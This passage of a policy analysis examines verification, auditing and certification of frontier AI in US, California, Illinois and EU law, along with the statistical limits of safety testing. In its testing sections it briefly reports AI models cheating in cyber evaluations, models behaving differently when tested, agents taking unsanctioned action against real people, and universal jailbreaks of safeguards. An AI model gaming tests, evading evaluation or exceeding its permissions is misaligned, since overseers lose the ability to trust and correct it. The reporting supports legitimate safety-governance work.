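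Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, Anthropic says, agreed that they were extremely strong. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that, in exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government.

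Hadfield argues that the government and a leading developer were in a public standoff with no neutral way to settle it. She takes no side on whether Fable 5 was dangerous. CAISI had acted much like a reference laboratory, testing the safeguards while others decided, but it is part of the department that issued the order. A private verifier would have been more independent of the government, though Anthropic might have been paying it.

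But more testing would not have settled the whole dispute, because the two sides also disagreed about whether a narrow way round the safeguards justified withdrawing the model. Anthropic notes that governments have no agreed standard for when to act, and has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Hadfield's plan would help if the government set a clear threshold first, but so would a public laboratory applying the same threshold.

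The dispute also complicates the argument that developers share less with a body that can punish them, because Anthropic promised the government more access after the order. But a company whose main product is shut down over a disputed finding may be more reluctant to volunteer the next one. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in law.

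The US government also pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. An article in Lawfare proposed replacing such ad hoc measures with a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokers under a government agency's supervision. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a similar proposal in July 2026, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. A body modelled closely on FINRA would combine rule-writing with enforcement and leave both largely to the industry.

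### Who sets the threshold under Executive Order 14409?

Ten days before the government acted against Fable 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary system for examining new models. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directs several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

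The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that this voluntary approach could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, and contrasts it with the suspension of Anthropic's model. Even without licensing, the government could stop a release under export law.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Iris Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Secrecy makes this worse, because outsiders can't repeat a classified test. If the NSA set the threshold too high, a dangerous model could escape early examination, and few people would know.

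Liu proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and parts of MITRE, as third-party assessors. They already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Liu accepts that another assessor would add time and cost, but considers both manageable.

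The centres would be less independent of the government. Under Liu's plan, the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them. An assessor that depends on defence contracts may hesitate to tell the NSA that its threshold is wrong. CAISI would at least be in a different department, but the order gives its parent, NIST, only a consultative role.

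## What roles do American laws and bills of 2026 give to independent verifiers?

Several American laws and bills of 2026 rely on private organisations to check AI developers, as Hadfield recommends. An independent verification organisation (IVO), or verifier, is a private body that government has approved for this work. Illinois has passed the first American law that makes large AI developers hire an outside auditor. California will approve verifiers but doesn't make anyone use them, and Virginia has only ordered a study. In Congress, a bipartisan draft would have had CAISI license verifiers and leave the assessment of developers to them.

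### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published the Great American AI Act in early June 2026 as a discussion draft, a text that members of Congress circulate for comment before introducing a bill. Its main duties applied to frontier model developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Each would have to publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks.

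According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, a licensed verifier would audit whether the developer had complied with the Act and assess whether the framework reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

The second job, judging whether the framework is adequate, is much harder. Suppose the framework for Wren, the imaginary model that is good at finding weaknesses in software, requires that three outside experts try to misuse the model before release. To check compliance, a verifier would confirm that the company hired the experts and acted on their findings as promised. To judge adequacy, the verifier would have to decide whether three experts are enough and whether the company's rules for acting on their findings are strict enough. That is close to certification, and it needs a standard. The draft included a definition of an acceptable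 level, and Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the draft adds that the Secretary of Commerce could set minimum quality standards.

A draft federal bill would require developers to retain a verifier twice a year and give it unredacted documents and access to staff, according to *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a state bill. The verifier would send its reports to CAISI and to any state attorney general who chose to receive them. If it found a violation, it could refer the case to the federal attorney general or a participating state attorney general, who could seek a court order against the developer. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

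CAISI's own sanctions would apply to verifiers, whose licences it could revoke if they lost their independence, used obsolete methods or broke the rules. This licensing role would require staff. OSHA, for example, spent years deciding whether one laboratory's owner made it unfit to test electrical goods. The draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, compared with a current appropriation of $15 million, and let it charge fees and pay experts above the normal federal scale.

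CAISI would also keep evaluating models itself and writing voluntary standards. The EU bars its notifying authorities from doing assessments. CAISI, however, would have less reason to treat verifiers as rivals, because it would not be selling its tests to developers. Its own tests could also help it notice when a verifier had missed something serious. But CAISI might be slow to revoke a licence if that meant admitting it had approved the wrong organisation.

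Trahan's office justifies using private verifiers by calling them "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". It also argues that enforcement by both federal and state attorneys general would keep the system working if the federal government failed to act. In return for national rules, the draft would have stopped states for three years from passing or enforcing laws aimed specifically at AI model development, a restriction lawyers call preemption.

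### What the FRONTIER Act kept

On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the draft's provisions on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that this took seven weeks, which is fast for Congress.

HR 9925 kept the June draft's licensed verifiers but required them for fewer companies. BillTrack50 explains that only "very large" developers would need continuing assessments by a verifier, and PolicyRisk's *HR9925* puts the revenue threshold for this group at $5 billion. The bill also extended ordinary outside audits to smaller companies, requiring them annually for developers with revenue above $50 million, according to PolicyRisk. The June draft had set a single threshold of $500 million for both requirements.

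The July bill gave an Under Secretary the power to license verifiers, and told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to monitor whether the market had enough of them. The verifier's main task remained the same. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, says it would be to assess whether a developer's framework, properly followed, is adequate to reduce catastrophic risk.

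The July bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A company that disobeyed could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million and possibly criminal charges. The bill would thus combine private assessments with a supervisor's strongest power. But the Secretary could use that power only in emergencies, so a verifier's finding that Wren's framework was weak would not by itself be grounds to stop the release.

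LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House sent the bill to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it. One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, wanted a committee to amend and vote on it in September. After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, he also hoped to add rules on containing models, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

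Trahan has since revised the bill. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes a version that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. It would not set binding federal safety standards or override stronger state laws, so Illinois could keep its compulsory audit even if the bill passed. Congress had not passed it by 4 December. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

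### California approves verifiers that nobody has to hire

Governor Newsom signed two California laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 deals with verifiers, and AB 1405 with AI auditors in general.

The final text of *SB 813*, reproduced by GovBuddy (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for approving, or "designating", verifiers. Applicants must show they are qualified and propose the benchmarks and methods they would use. The agency must consider whether they employ enough technical experts, manage conflicts of interest and reach conclusions free of control by the company they assess. A verifier may charge that company a market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result.

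The agency must also write procedures for suspending a verifier or ending its designation, for example after a misleading report or a lapse in cybersecurity. Each verifier must report its methods and any relevant changes in its funding to the agency and the Legislature every year, but it can redact trade secrets and sensitive security information.

SB 813 explicitly does not require anyone to hire a verifier or undergo an audit to develop, deploy or operate AI in California. It also attaches no penalty to a bad assessment. If a company hired a verifier that found its model dangerous, the bill would not stop the company from releasing the model or require it to publish the finding.

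AB 1405 is stricter, but mainly towards auditors. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the same agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered" audit without registering. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, so it need not involve testing a model.

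To register, an auditor pays a fee and supplies information such as its qualifications, the standards it uses and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The law makes the auditor responsible for assigning people with the necessary skills. It does not tell the agency to examine the auditor's competence before registration, as an accreditation body would. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the state's attorney general. If the report concerns a licensed accountant, the agency passes it to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates.

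The independence rules bar auditors from evaluating their own work or taking a job with the client during the audit. Someone who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months can't work on its audit. An earlier version also banned auditors from joining a client within 12 months after finishing an audit, but legislators dropped that ban, so an auditor who hopes for a job at the company can seek one as soon as the audit ends.

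At the end of the audit, the auditor gives the client a signed report. It must list any deficiencies, suggest fixes where appropriate, and state what the auditor couldn't check because of missing evidence or access. AB 1405 does not require the client to publish the report or give it to the state.

California had tried to require audits before. The Assembly committee lists several AI bills that lost an audit requirement before passing, including SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier models. Business groups argued in a letter on AB 1405 that the AI auditing profession barely existed and had no agreed rules. The committee's analysts concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit and by what standards. California has now built part of that framework and can make its use compulsory later.

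### Illinois makes the audit compulsory

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in early July 2026. The act covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each must have an outside audit every year from 1 January 2028.

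According to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the developer chooses an auditor with "demonstrated competence", including experience working with experts in frontier-model safety. The state does not license auditors. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result.

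The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, which includes following its own published framework. The developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, but can require it to read documents on the premises and take no copies. Unlike a verifier under the federal draft, the auditor does not have to decide whether the framework is adequate. If Wren's developer promised to hire three experts and did so, it passes on that point even if it should have hired ten.

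The report must describe and explain any material departure from the Act and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, by suing for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An unfavorable audit therefore doesn't stop a release, but it can give the attorney general evidence and embarrass the company.

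Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of auditors. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or be too close to the companies. A developer could cite a California designation as evidence that its auditor is competent, but California's criteria are not due until the day the Illinois audit duty begins.

Virginia's HB 797 commits the state only to studying the subject. The table compares the main provisions.

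| Law or bill | Who approves the verifier or auditor | What it assesses | Compulsory? | After a bad result | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | CAISI, by licence | Compliance, and whether the framework is adequate | Yes, above $500 million in revenue | Report to CAISI; possible referral for enforcement | Federal and state attorneys general |
| FRONTIER Act (July version), licensed verifiers | An Under Secretary, by licence | Whether the framework is adequate | Yes, for "very large" developers | The government can suspend a model if the danger is catastrophic and imminent | The Secretary of Commerce, for emergency orders |
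| California SB 813 | The Government Operations Agency | Risks of an AI system or model | No | No set consequence | The agency, against verifiers only |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody; auditors register | Controls needed to comply with state law | Auditors must register; companies need no audit unless another law requires one | The auditor tells the client what to fix | The agency and the attorney general, against auditors only |
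| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody; the developer chooses | Compliance with the Act | Yes, every year from 2028 | Redacted report goes to the public and the state; possible lawsuit | The Illinois attorney general |
| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody | Nothing yet | No | None | Nobody |

### What gives a certificate legal force?

A certificate has the most force when the law makes it a condition of sale, as the EU does for some face-recognition systems. None of the state laws does this for AI. Illinois punishes a developer that skips the required audit, but the developer can release a model without a favourable report.

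A law can also create a presumption of compliance, as the EU does for products that follow harmonised standards. Illinois instead lets a developer satisfy the Act by complying with a federal law that the state has designated as substantially equivalent. If Congress created a strong system of licensed verifiers, Illinois could accept that system in place of the state's own audit.

Finally, a certificate can help a company when someone sues it. This benefit was the original attraction of SB 813, but it shrank over the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The bill at first concerned how long occupational therapists should keep patients' records. Amendments replaced that text with a plan for California's attorney general to approve private organisations to certify AI models and applications.

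In that version, certification was an affirmative defence against claims for personal injury or property damage, meaning it would have defeated a claim even if the accusations were true. If criminals had used Wren to shut down a hospital's computers and an injured patient had sued the developer, the developer could have won by proving that Wren was certified at the time. This resembles Ball's proposal and carries the same risk from lax certifiers.

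The next version weakened the protection to a rebuttable presumption. The court would have assumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, but the patient could have rebutted this with evidence such as emails showing that managers ignored a warning. The certificate would still have helped the developer, because a patient may struggle to obtain such evidence from an AI company.

Legislators then removed the presumption. By January 2026, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), the bill had become a plan for a state commission on AI standards. In July the Assembly committee proposed a much milder clause, which became part of the final law. Under this clause, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm. In the hospital case, the judge or jury would weigh that fact with the other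 evidence. The clause doesn't mention the audit's findings, but the patient's lawyer would surely ask to see them.

The clause also has a gap, because the final law refers to standards "identified" under it without specifying how the agency should identify them. The July bill required the commission to write two sets of standards, one for basic legal compliance and a more demanding one for advanced safety, but amendments on 24 August removed both the commission and its standards. Until the agency or a court settles the question, a company can't be sure that its audit will count.

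The federal draft of June 2026 would have made verifiers immune from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited, according to Trahan's summary, which mentions no exception for careless work. The draft preserved product liability claims, so the hospital patient could still sue Wren's developer, but not the verifier that had approved the developer's framework.

Without this immunity there might be few verifiers, because a small testing company could hardly buy insurance against a lawsuit over a catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act and the Illinois law define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. But immunity would also remove one of the main reasons for a verifier to be careful. A careless verifier could still lose its licence, but only if CAISI noticed the poor work. Congress could instead cap a verifier's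 damages, or protect it only if it had followed professional standards. Under either rule, a careless verifier could still have to pay damages.

### Supporters and opponents

OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois law, according to the Assembly committee. Companies of their size can afford a compliance audit, and the law does not let the auditor block a model.

Anthropic has asked for more than any of the state laws, including Illinois's, requires. In 2024 it favoured outside testing but thought government and industry should experiment before fixing the rules. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties for dangers in four areas: cyber-attacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the others. He wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of models that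 failed. Anthropic also proposed that evaluators publish their disagreements with a developer's own risk report, and that the government or a shared fund pay them.

Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, sponsored SB 813 and welcomed the federal FRONTIER Act. Fathom argues that the act sets one public goal, adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and lets competing verifiers improve how they check it. This approach avoids writing into law a testing method that might soon be out of date. The government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved unreliable, but it would first have to recognise the unreliable work, which may be difficult if the disasters that would expose it are rare.

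The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, opposed SB 813 to the end. It argued that California was creating official verifiers before deciding which uses of AI needed them. It also objected that customers and courts might trust a verifier because the state had approved it, even though the bill did not require applicants to have minimum experience, recognised accreditation or independently tested methods. The agency could still add such requirements to its criteria, but the final law doesn't oblige it to.

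The Alliance also warned that companies might feel forced to buy audits in case they were sued, even though the audits are legally voluntary. Its members have a stake in avoiding that cost, but their interests differ. They include OpenAI, which backed the compulsory audit in Illinois, and the accounting firm EY, which could sell audits.

Safety groups tended to support verifiers while opposing the federal draft's limits on state laws. The Alliance for Secure AI endorsed SB 813 in July because it would separate the experts who set standards from those who apply them, but the August amendments largely removed that separation. In June its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, had praised the Great American AI Act's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed its preemption of state laws, ArcaMax reported. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, complained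 that the draft would turn the minimum set by current state laws into a maximum. Trahan's revised bill would avoid this by leaving stronger state laws in place.

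## Are there standards and tests good enough to certify against?

Certifiers need a standard to judge whether a developer's safety framework is good enough, a judgment that verifiers would have made under the June federal draft. They have more agreed criteria for how a company manages risk than for how a model behaves. Companies can be assessed against an international standard from 2023 and, since July 2026, a European one for providers of high-risk AI systems. Many tests exist for models, but very few have an agreed pass mark.

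### Certifying a company's management

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to control its work with AI. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, choose controls to reduce those risks, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, on matters such as data quality and documentation, and the organisation can leave one out if it explains why.

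The certifier's auditors read the company's procedures, then interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow those procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter annual audits in between.

Auditors at the company that made Wren, the imaginary frontier model, might ask for the risk assessment that company rules require before every release. They would check that the right manager had signed it and that engineers had taken the measures it called for. They would not test whether Wren could help someone break into a computer. The company also decides how much risk to accept, so it could keep its certificate even if its managers knowingly accepted a serious danger, as long as they recorded their reasons properly.

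A buyer therefore cannot learn from a 42001 certificate whether a particular model is safe. Anthropic obtained one in January 2025 and has since released several generations of models. The certificate may not cover the whole company either, because the company proposes which activities the auditors will examine.

Certifiers started issuing these certificates before anyone had agreed what their auditors needed to know about AI. In July 2025, ISO and IEC published requirements for certifiers in ISO/IEC 42006, which adds to the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. According to ISO (2025), it is meant to ensure that certifiers have the competence and rigour to assess organisations that develop, deploy or offer AI. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) explains that a new certification market needed its own competence criteria for certifiers' staff. IEC (2025) classes the work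 as third-party conformity assessment, so it is certification in the strict sense, but it covers an organisation's management, not its products.

### The European standards

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, but an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create a presumption that they meet this duty. ISO/IEC 42001 starts from the organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act is about risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, therefore drafted a separate standard, prEN 18286, and issued the draft on 30 October 2025. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* describes it as translating Article 17 of the Act into concrete controls that a company can apply and audit.

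The final version, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026 and is the first standard written to support the EU AI Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October as the date of its entry into force as a harmonised standard. A provider that follows it gains a presumption of conformity for its quality management system, but must still show that the AI system itself meets the Act's other requirements.

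The standards for those other requirements were still drafts in mid-2026. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for enquiry in May, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), which covers record-keeping and documentation among other things, had reached the same stage. The cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), was circulating as a draft in July.

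Some of these requirements will be much easier to certify than others. For remote biometric systems, such as the face-recognition cameras at the stadium gates, the draft on record-keeping covers records of when the system was in use, which reference database it searched, what input data it used and who reviewed the results. An assessor can check the logs for these entries. Accuracy is harder to certify because the Act requires only an "appropriate" level. A committee can standardise how to count wrong matches, but an error rate that is acceptable at a stadium may be far too high for a police investigation.

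The European standards are late for several reasons. The Commission requested them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, before legislators had finished the Act, and later had to revise its request to match the final text. The committees could not simply adopt international standards, which mostly treat risk as a matter for the organisation. They also had to write requirements that protect fundamental rights, a subject that product-safety engineers rarely handle. Hundreds of experts with different employers and interests had to reach consensus. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to let drafts be published after a successful enquiry, without the usual final vote. This saves months but gives national bodies one less chance to catch a mistake.

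All of this work concerns high-risk systems. It will not produce a pass mark for a frontier model like Wren.

### Why a pass mark is hard to set

AI safety institutes have begun to agree on how to test models. Nine countries and the EU belong to a group that began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its present name is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). In July 2026 the network completed its first best-practice guidance, which is for outside organisations that test models.

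NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers tests that software can grade, often with the help of another AI model. It excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards, measurements of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and studies of how much a model helps people do a task. It also leaves tests of AI agents and the interpretation of results to other guidance. Certifying Wren would require agreed methods for most of the areas it leaves out.

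Within its narrow scope, the guidance deals with problems that could make a pass mark misleading. One is that a test may not measure the risk it is named after. Suppose a standard limits Wren's "ability to carry out cyber-attacks", and testers measure this with 500 multiple-choice questions about computer security. Wren might answer them all correctly and still be unable to break into anything, or do badly but succeed in an attack because it can look facts up. NAAIMES advise testers to define the ability precisely before they choose a test, and to justify the test by its connection with real applications. They also warn that automatic grading can lead testers to choose abilities that are easy for a machine to score.

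Scores can mislead in other ways too. A model trained on a test's questions will score higher on them than on new ones. Once all the leading models score near the top of a test, the test no longer distinguishes between them. A pass mark on such a test would soon be out of date, whereas electrical standards can stay useful for decades.

A second difficulty is that testers can get more out of a model by giving it better instructions, better tools or more time. UK AISI reported in summer 2026 that standard tests cap how much computing power an AI agent can use, and that raising the cap changes the agent's measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve and how fast the field appears to be advancing. Earlier that year, work with the security company Irregular showed that testers need large budgets to understand what recent models can do in cyber-attacks.

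So the finding that Wren cannot complete a simulated attack means little without the computing budget for each attempt. If the standard caps computing at $100 per attempt, the certificate gives no assurance about a criminal group that spends $10,000. The certificate also loses value as computing gets cheaper, even if Wren never changes.

NAAIMES recommend that testers always score different models' answers by the same criteria. But they leave open how far testers should standardise the instructions they give the models, because a prompt that suits one model may make another seem less capable than it is. A certifier wants to give every applicant the same test, but a fixed test will underestimate some models. If each laboratory adapts the test to the model, two laboratories may reach different verdicts on Wren, and a developer that fails can blame the laboratory. A committee could perhaps standardise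 the effort instead, by giving every laboratory the same number of expert days and the same computing budget. It could also require laboratories to record each change they make to the test, but results would still depend on the experts' skill.

Results also vary between runs, because a model's answers are partly random. Suppose Wren completes a certain attack 30% of the time. A tester who tries it five times has a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of seeing no success at all, and might report that Wren can't do it. Running the test more times reduces this problem but costs money. UK AISI has released a tool that repeats each test until the result is precise or stable enough. A certifier could use something similar, provided it fixed the stopping rule in advance so that nobody could stop when the score happened to look good.

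The AI models that grade the answers can also make mistakes. NAAIMES says testers should compare automatic scores with human judgements on a representative sample. In July 2025, UK AISI published a statistical method for assessing such graders.

In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model cheats when it reaches the goal by a route the testers did not intend, for example by finding the answer in the test environment instead of breaking into the target. Testers who count this as a success overstate the model's skill at the intended task, but if they discard it, they may ignore a resourcefulness that would help a real attacker. Either way, someone has to read the record of what the model did, and a written standard would have to specify what counts as a success.

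Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Realistic tests help with this but create other dangers. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, UK AISI discovered that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It has since changed its test security and says that work remains. If certification depended on many private laboratories, each would have to contain such agents at least as well as the government's own specialists do.

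### What 3,000 clean trials prove

Suppose a committee solves these problems and decides that, to pass, Wren's safeguards must fail less than once in a thousand attempts. The testers then need to know how many trials to run.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of getting through one trial without a failure is 1 − *p*. The chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, testers need so many clean trials that a model failing at rate *p* would have had at most a 5% chance of producing them:

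(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*). ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so *n* is about 3/*p*. For a failure rate of one in a thousand, the testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

| Failure-free trials | Failure rate that testers can rule out | Expected failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 3 in 100 | About 30,000 |
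| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

A model that passes the 3,000-trial test could still fail almost 1,000 times in a million uses, and a popular chatbot receives a million requests in well under an hour. Many buyers would accept that many rude answers, but it is far too many if each failure gives someone working instructions for shutting down a hospital's computers. Ruling out such failures takes millions of trials. Software can run that many short tests, but experts can't check that many long ones by hand.

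The test can also reject good models. A model that fails once in 10,000 attempts is ten times better than the standard requires, yet it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. The committee could allow one failure, but the testers would then need about 4,740 trials to support the same claim.

Retakes make it easier for a model to pass by luck. A model exactly at the limit has only a 5% chance of passing one test, but if its developer can submit it unchanged to ten fresh tests, the chance of passing at least once rises to about 40%. A certifier would have to count the failed attempts as well as the successful one.

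All these figures assume that the trials are independent. If testers take 30 attacks and reword each one 100 times, they have 3,000 prompts. But if the rewordings of an attack all succeed or fail together, the testers have run only 30 independent trials, and can rule out failure rates above about one in ten, not one in a thousand.

The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble real use. Suppose the testers take their 3,000 prompts from ordinary customers, and Wren handles every one safely. After release, one request in a hundred comes from someone trying to get round the safeguards, and one in five of those attempts works. The overall failure rate is then 0.01 × 0.2, or two in a thousand, which is twice the limit. Running three million more ordinary prompts would not reveal the problem, because none of them comes from an attacker.

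Attackers also do not behave like a random sample. Someone who finds a way through will use it again and may tell others, so the failure rate can jump overnight. In February 2026 UK AISI described an automated technique that succeeded against the best-defended systems. It produces universal jailbreaks, which are ways round a model's safeguards that work for many different requests. A better requirement for safeguards might be that a skilled team with a stated budget fails to break them in, say, 200 hours. Laboratories could test that, but the certificate would still offer no assurance about a more skilled team or one with more time.

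Narrower AI systems are easier to measure. NIST has tested face-recognition software for more than two decades and can compare millions of photographs of people whose identities it knows, so it can run enough trials. But the photographs also have to resemble the ones a customer will use. A good result on well-lit visa photographs is weak evidence that the software will recognize faces in a stadium crowd in the rain.

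### From good practice to a standard

UK AISI's best-practice paper of 12 October 2026 sets out what developers should do while they build a model, and leaves pass marks for later. It names the practices and controls that the AI Security Institute considers most urgent. The paper followed the British prime minister's promise in September to work towards principles and standards for the secure and transparent development of the most capable systems. According to the institute, AI progress has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk and oversee their models, and risks now emerge earlier, during development.

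Although the practices are voluntary, the paper is a step towards standards, because committees find it easier to write a requirement when several companies already do the same thing and describe it in the same terms. The paper's concern with risks during development also strengthens the objection that a certificate issued just before release comes too late.

At least one developer is asking for standards too. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, calls for common measurements and incident-reporting procedures, with the United States in the lead. A week later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this documentation would amount to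 a safety case like the one UL 4600 requires, but OpenAI treats that as a distant goal. It acknowledges that it is hard to make such arguments as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody has dealt with before. OpenAI would have to meet any resulting standard, so it has an interest in what the standard contains. That interest makes its admission that the evidence is weak more credible, since stronger evidence would make its models easier to sell.

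### Should certification wait for the science?

One view is that certification should wait until the science has settled. Much of the argument for this comes from *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), which reports that most standards for managing AI risk predate frontier models and were designed for narrow systems, that there is no stable scientific consensus to replace them, and that some newer safety practices fit badly with established risk management or may undermine it. A committee that wrote a standard now might fix a weak method in place for years. The European timetable adds to this worry, because more than three years passed between the Commission's request and the first finished standard, and developers replace their models within months. UK AISI's findings about computing budgets and cheating also support waiting, because a pass mark set before them would probably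 have been wrong.

The opposing view, which underlies Hadfield's plan for licensed verifiers, is that nobody will build the science unless somebody needs it. UL's early years are a precedent, and ISO/IEC 42001 is a recent example. Companies wanted certificates, certifiers began to sell them, and a standard for the certifiers' competence followed about 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001 itself. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee adds a commercial motive, as it thinks Britain could become a leading exporter of AI assurance.

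The history of 42001 only partly supports this second view. Demand for certificates produced auditors and rules for auditors, but the auditors certify management, which was the easier half of the problem. It has not produced a way to tell whether Wren is safe. A company that needs a certificate by the end of the quarter wants a quick test that it will pass. Demand improves the tests only when it comes from someone who stands to lose money or lives if the tests are wrong, as Merrill's insurers did.

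California is trying something in between under SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice as an evidence dilemma, in which acting too early may entrench policies that don't work and waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. Under SB 53, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies get powers to verify the companies' claims. Public bodies can do this before anyone has agreed a pass mark, and the disclosures and incident reports may help to set one later. But as with the Illinois audit, a company can satisfy the verifiers by promising little. Ziosi and colleagues accept that the law is only a first step and that California will need stronger arrangements for evaluation.

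The two camps could also agree on certificates for much smaller claims. A laboratory could certify that a named version of Wren withstood a particular team for 200 hours with a given budget, and nobody would have to settle what "safe" means. Requiring a certificate for release is a bigger step, and two kinds of evidence would help justify it. The first is evidence that different laboratories reach the same verdict on the same model. Institutes can start collecting this now, since their network has already run joint testing exercises and, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), will next turn to guidance on testing agents. The second is evidence that models that pass cause less harm after release than models that fail. This will take longer to collect because it depends on developers reporting incidents and on some models being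 released despite failing.

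## What does a certificate cover once AI systems change and interact?

A laboratory might certify that a named version of Wren, the imaginary frontier model, withstood a team of attackers for 200 hours. But customers usually use a product that somebody has built around the model, and both the product and the model keep changing. Some customers will also run hundreds of copies of Wren as agents that build on one another's work, and a test of a single copy reveals little about the group.

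### What does the certifier examine?

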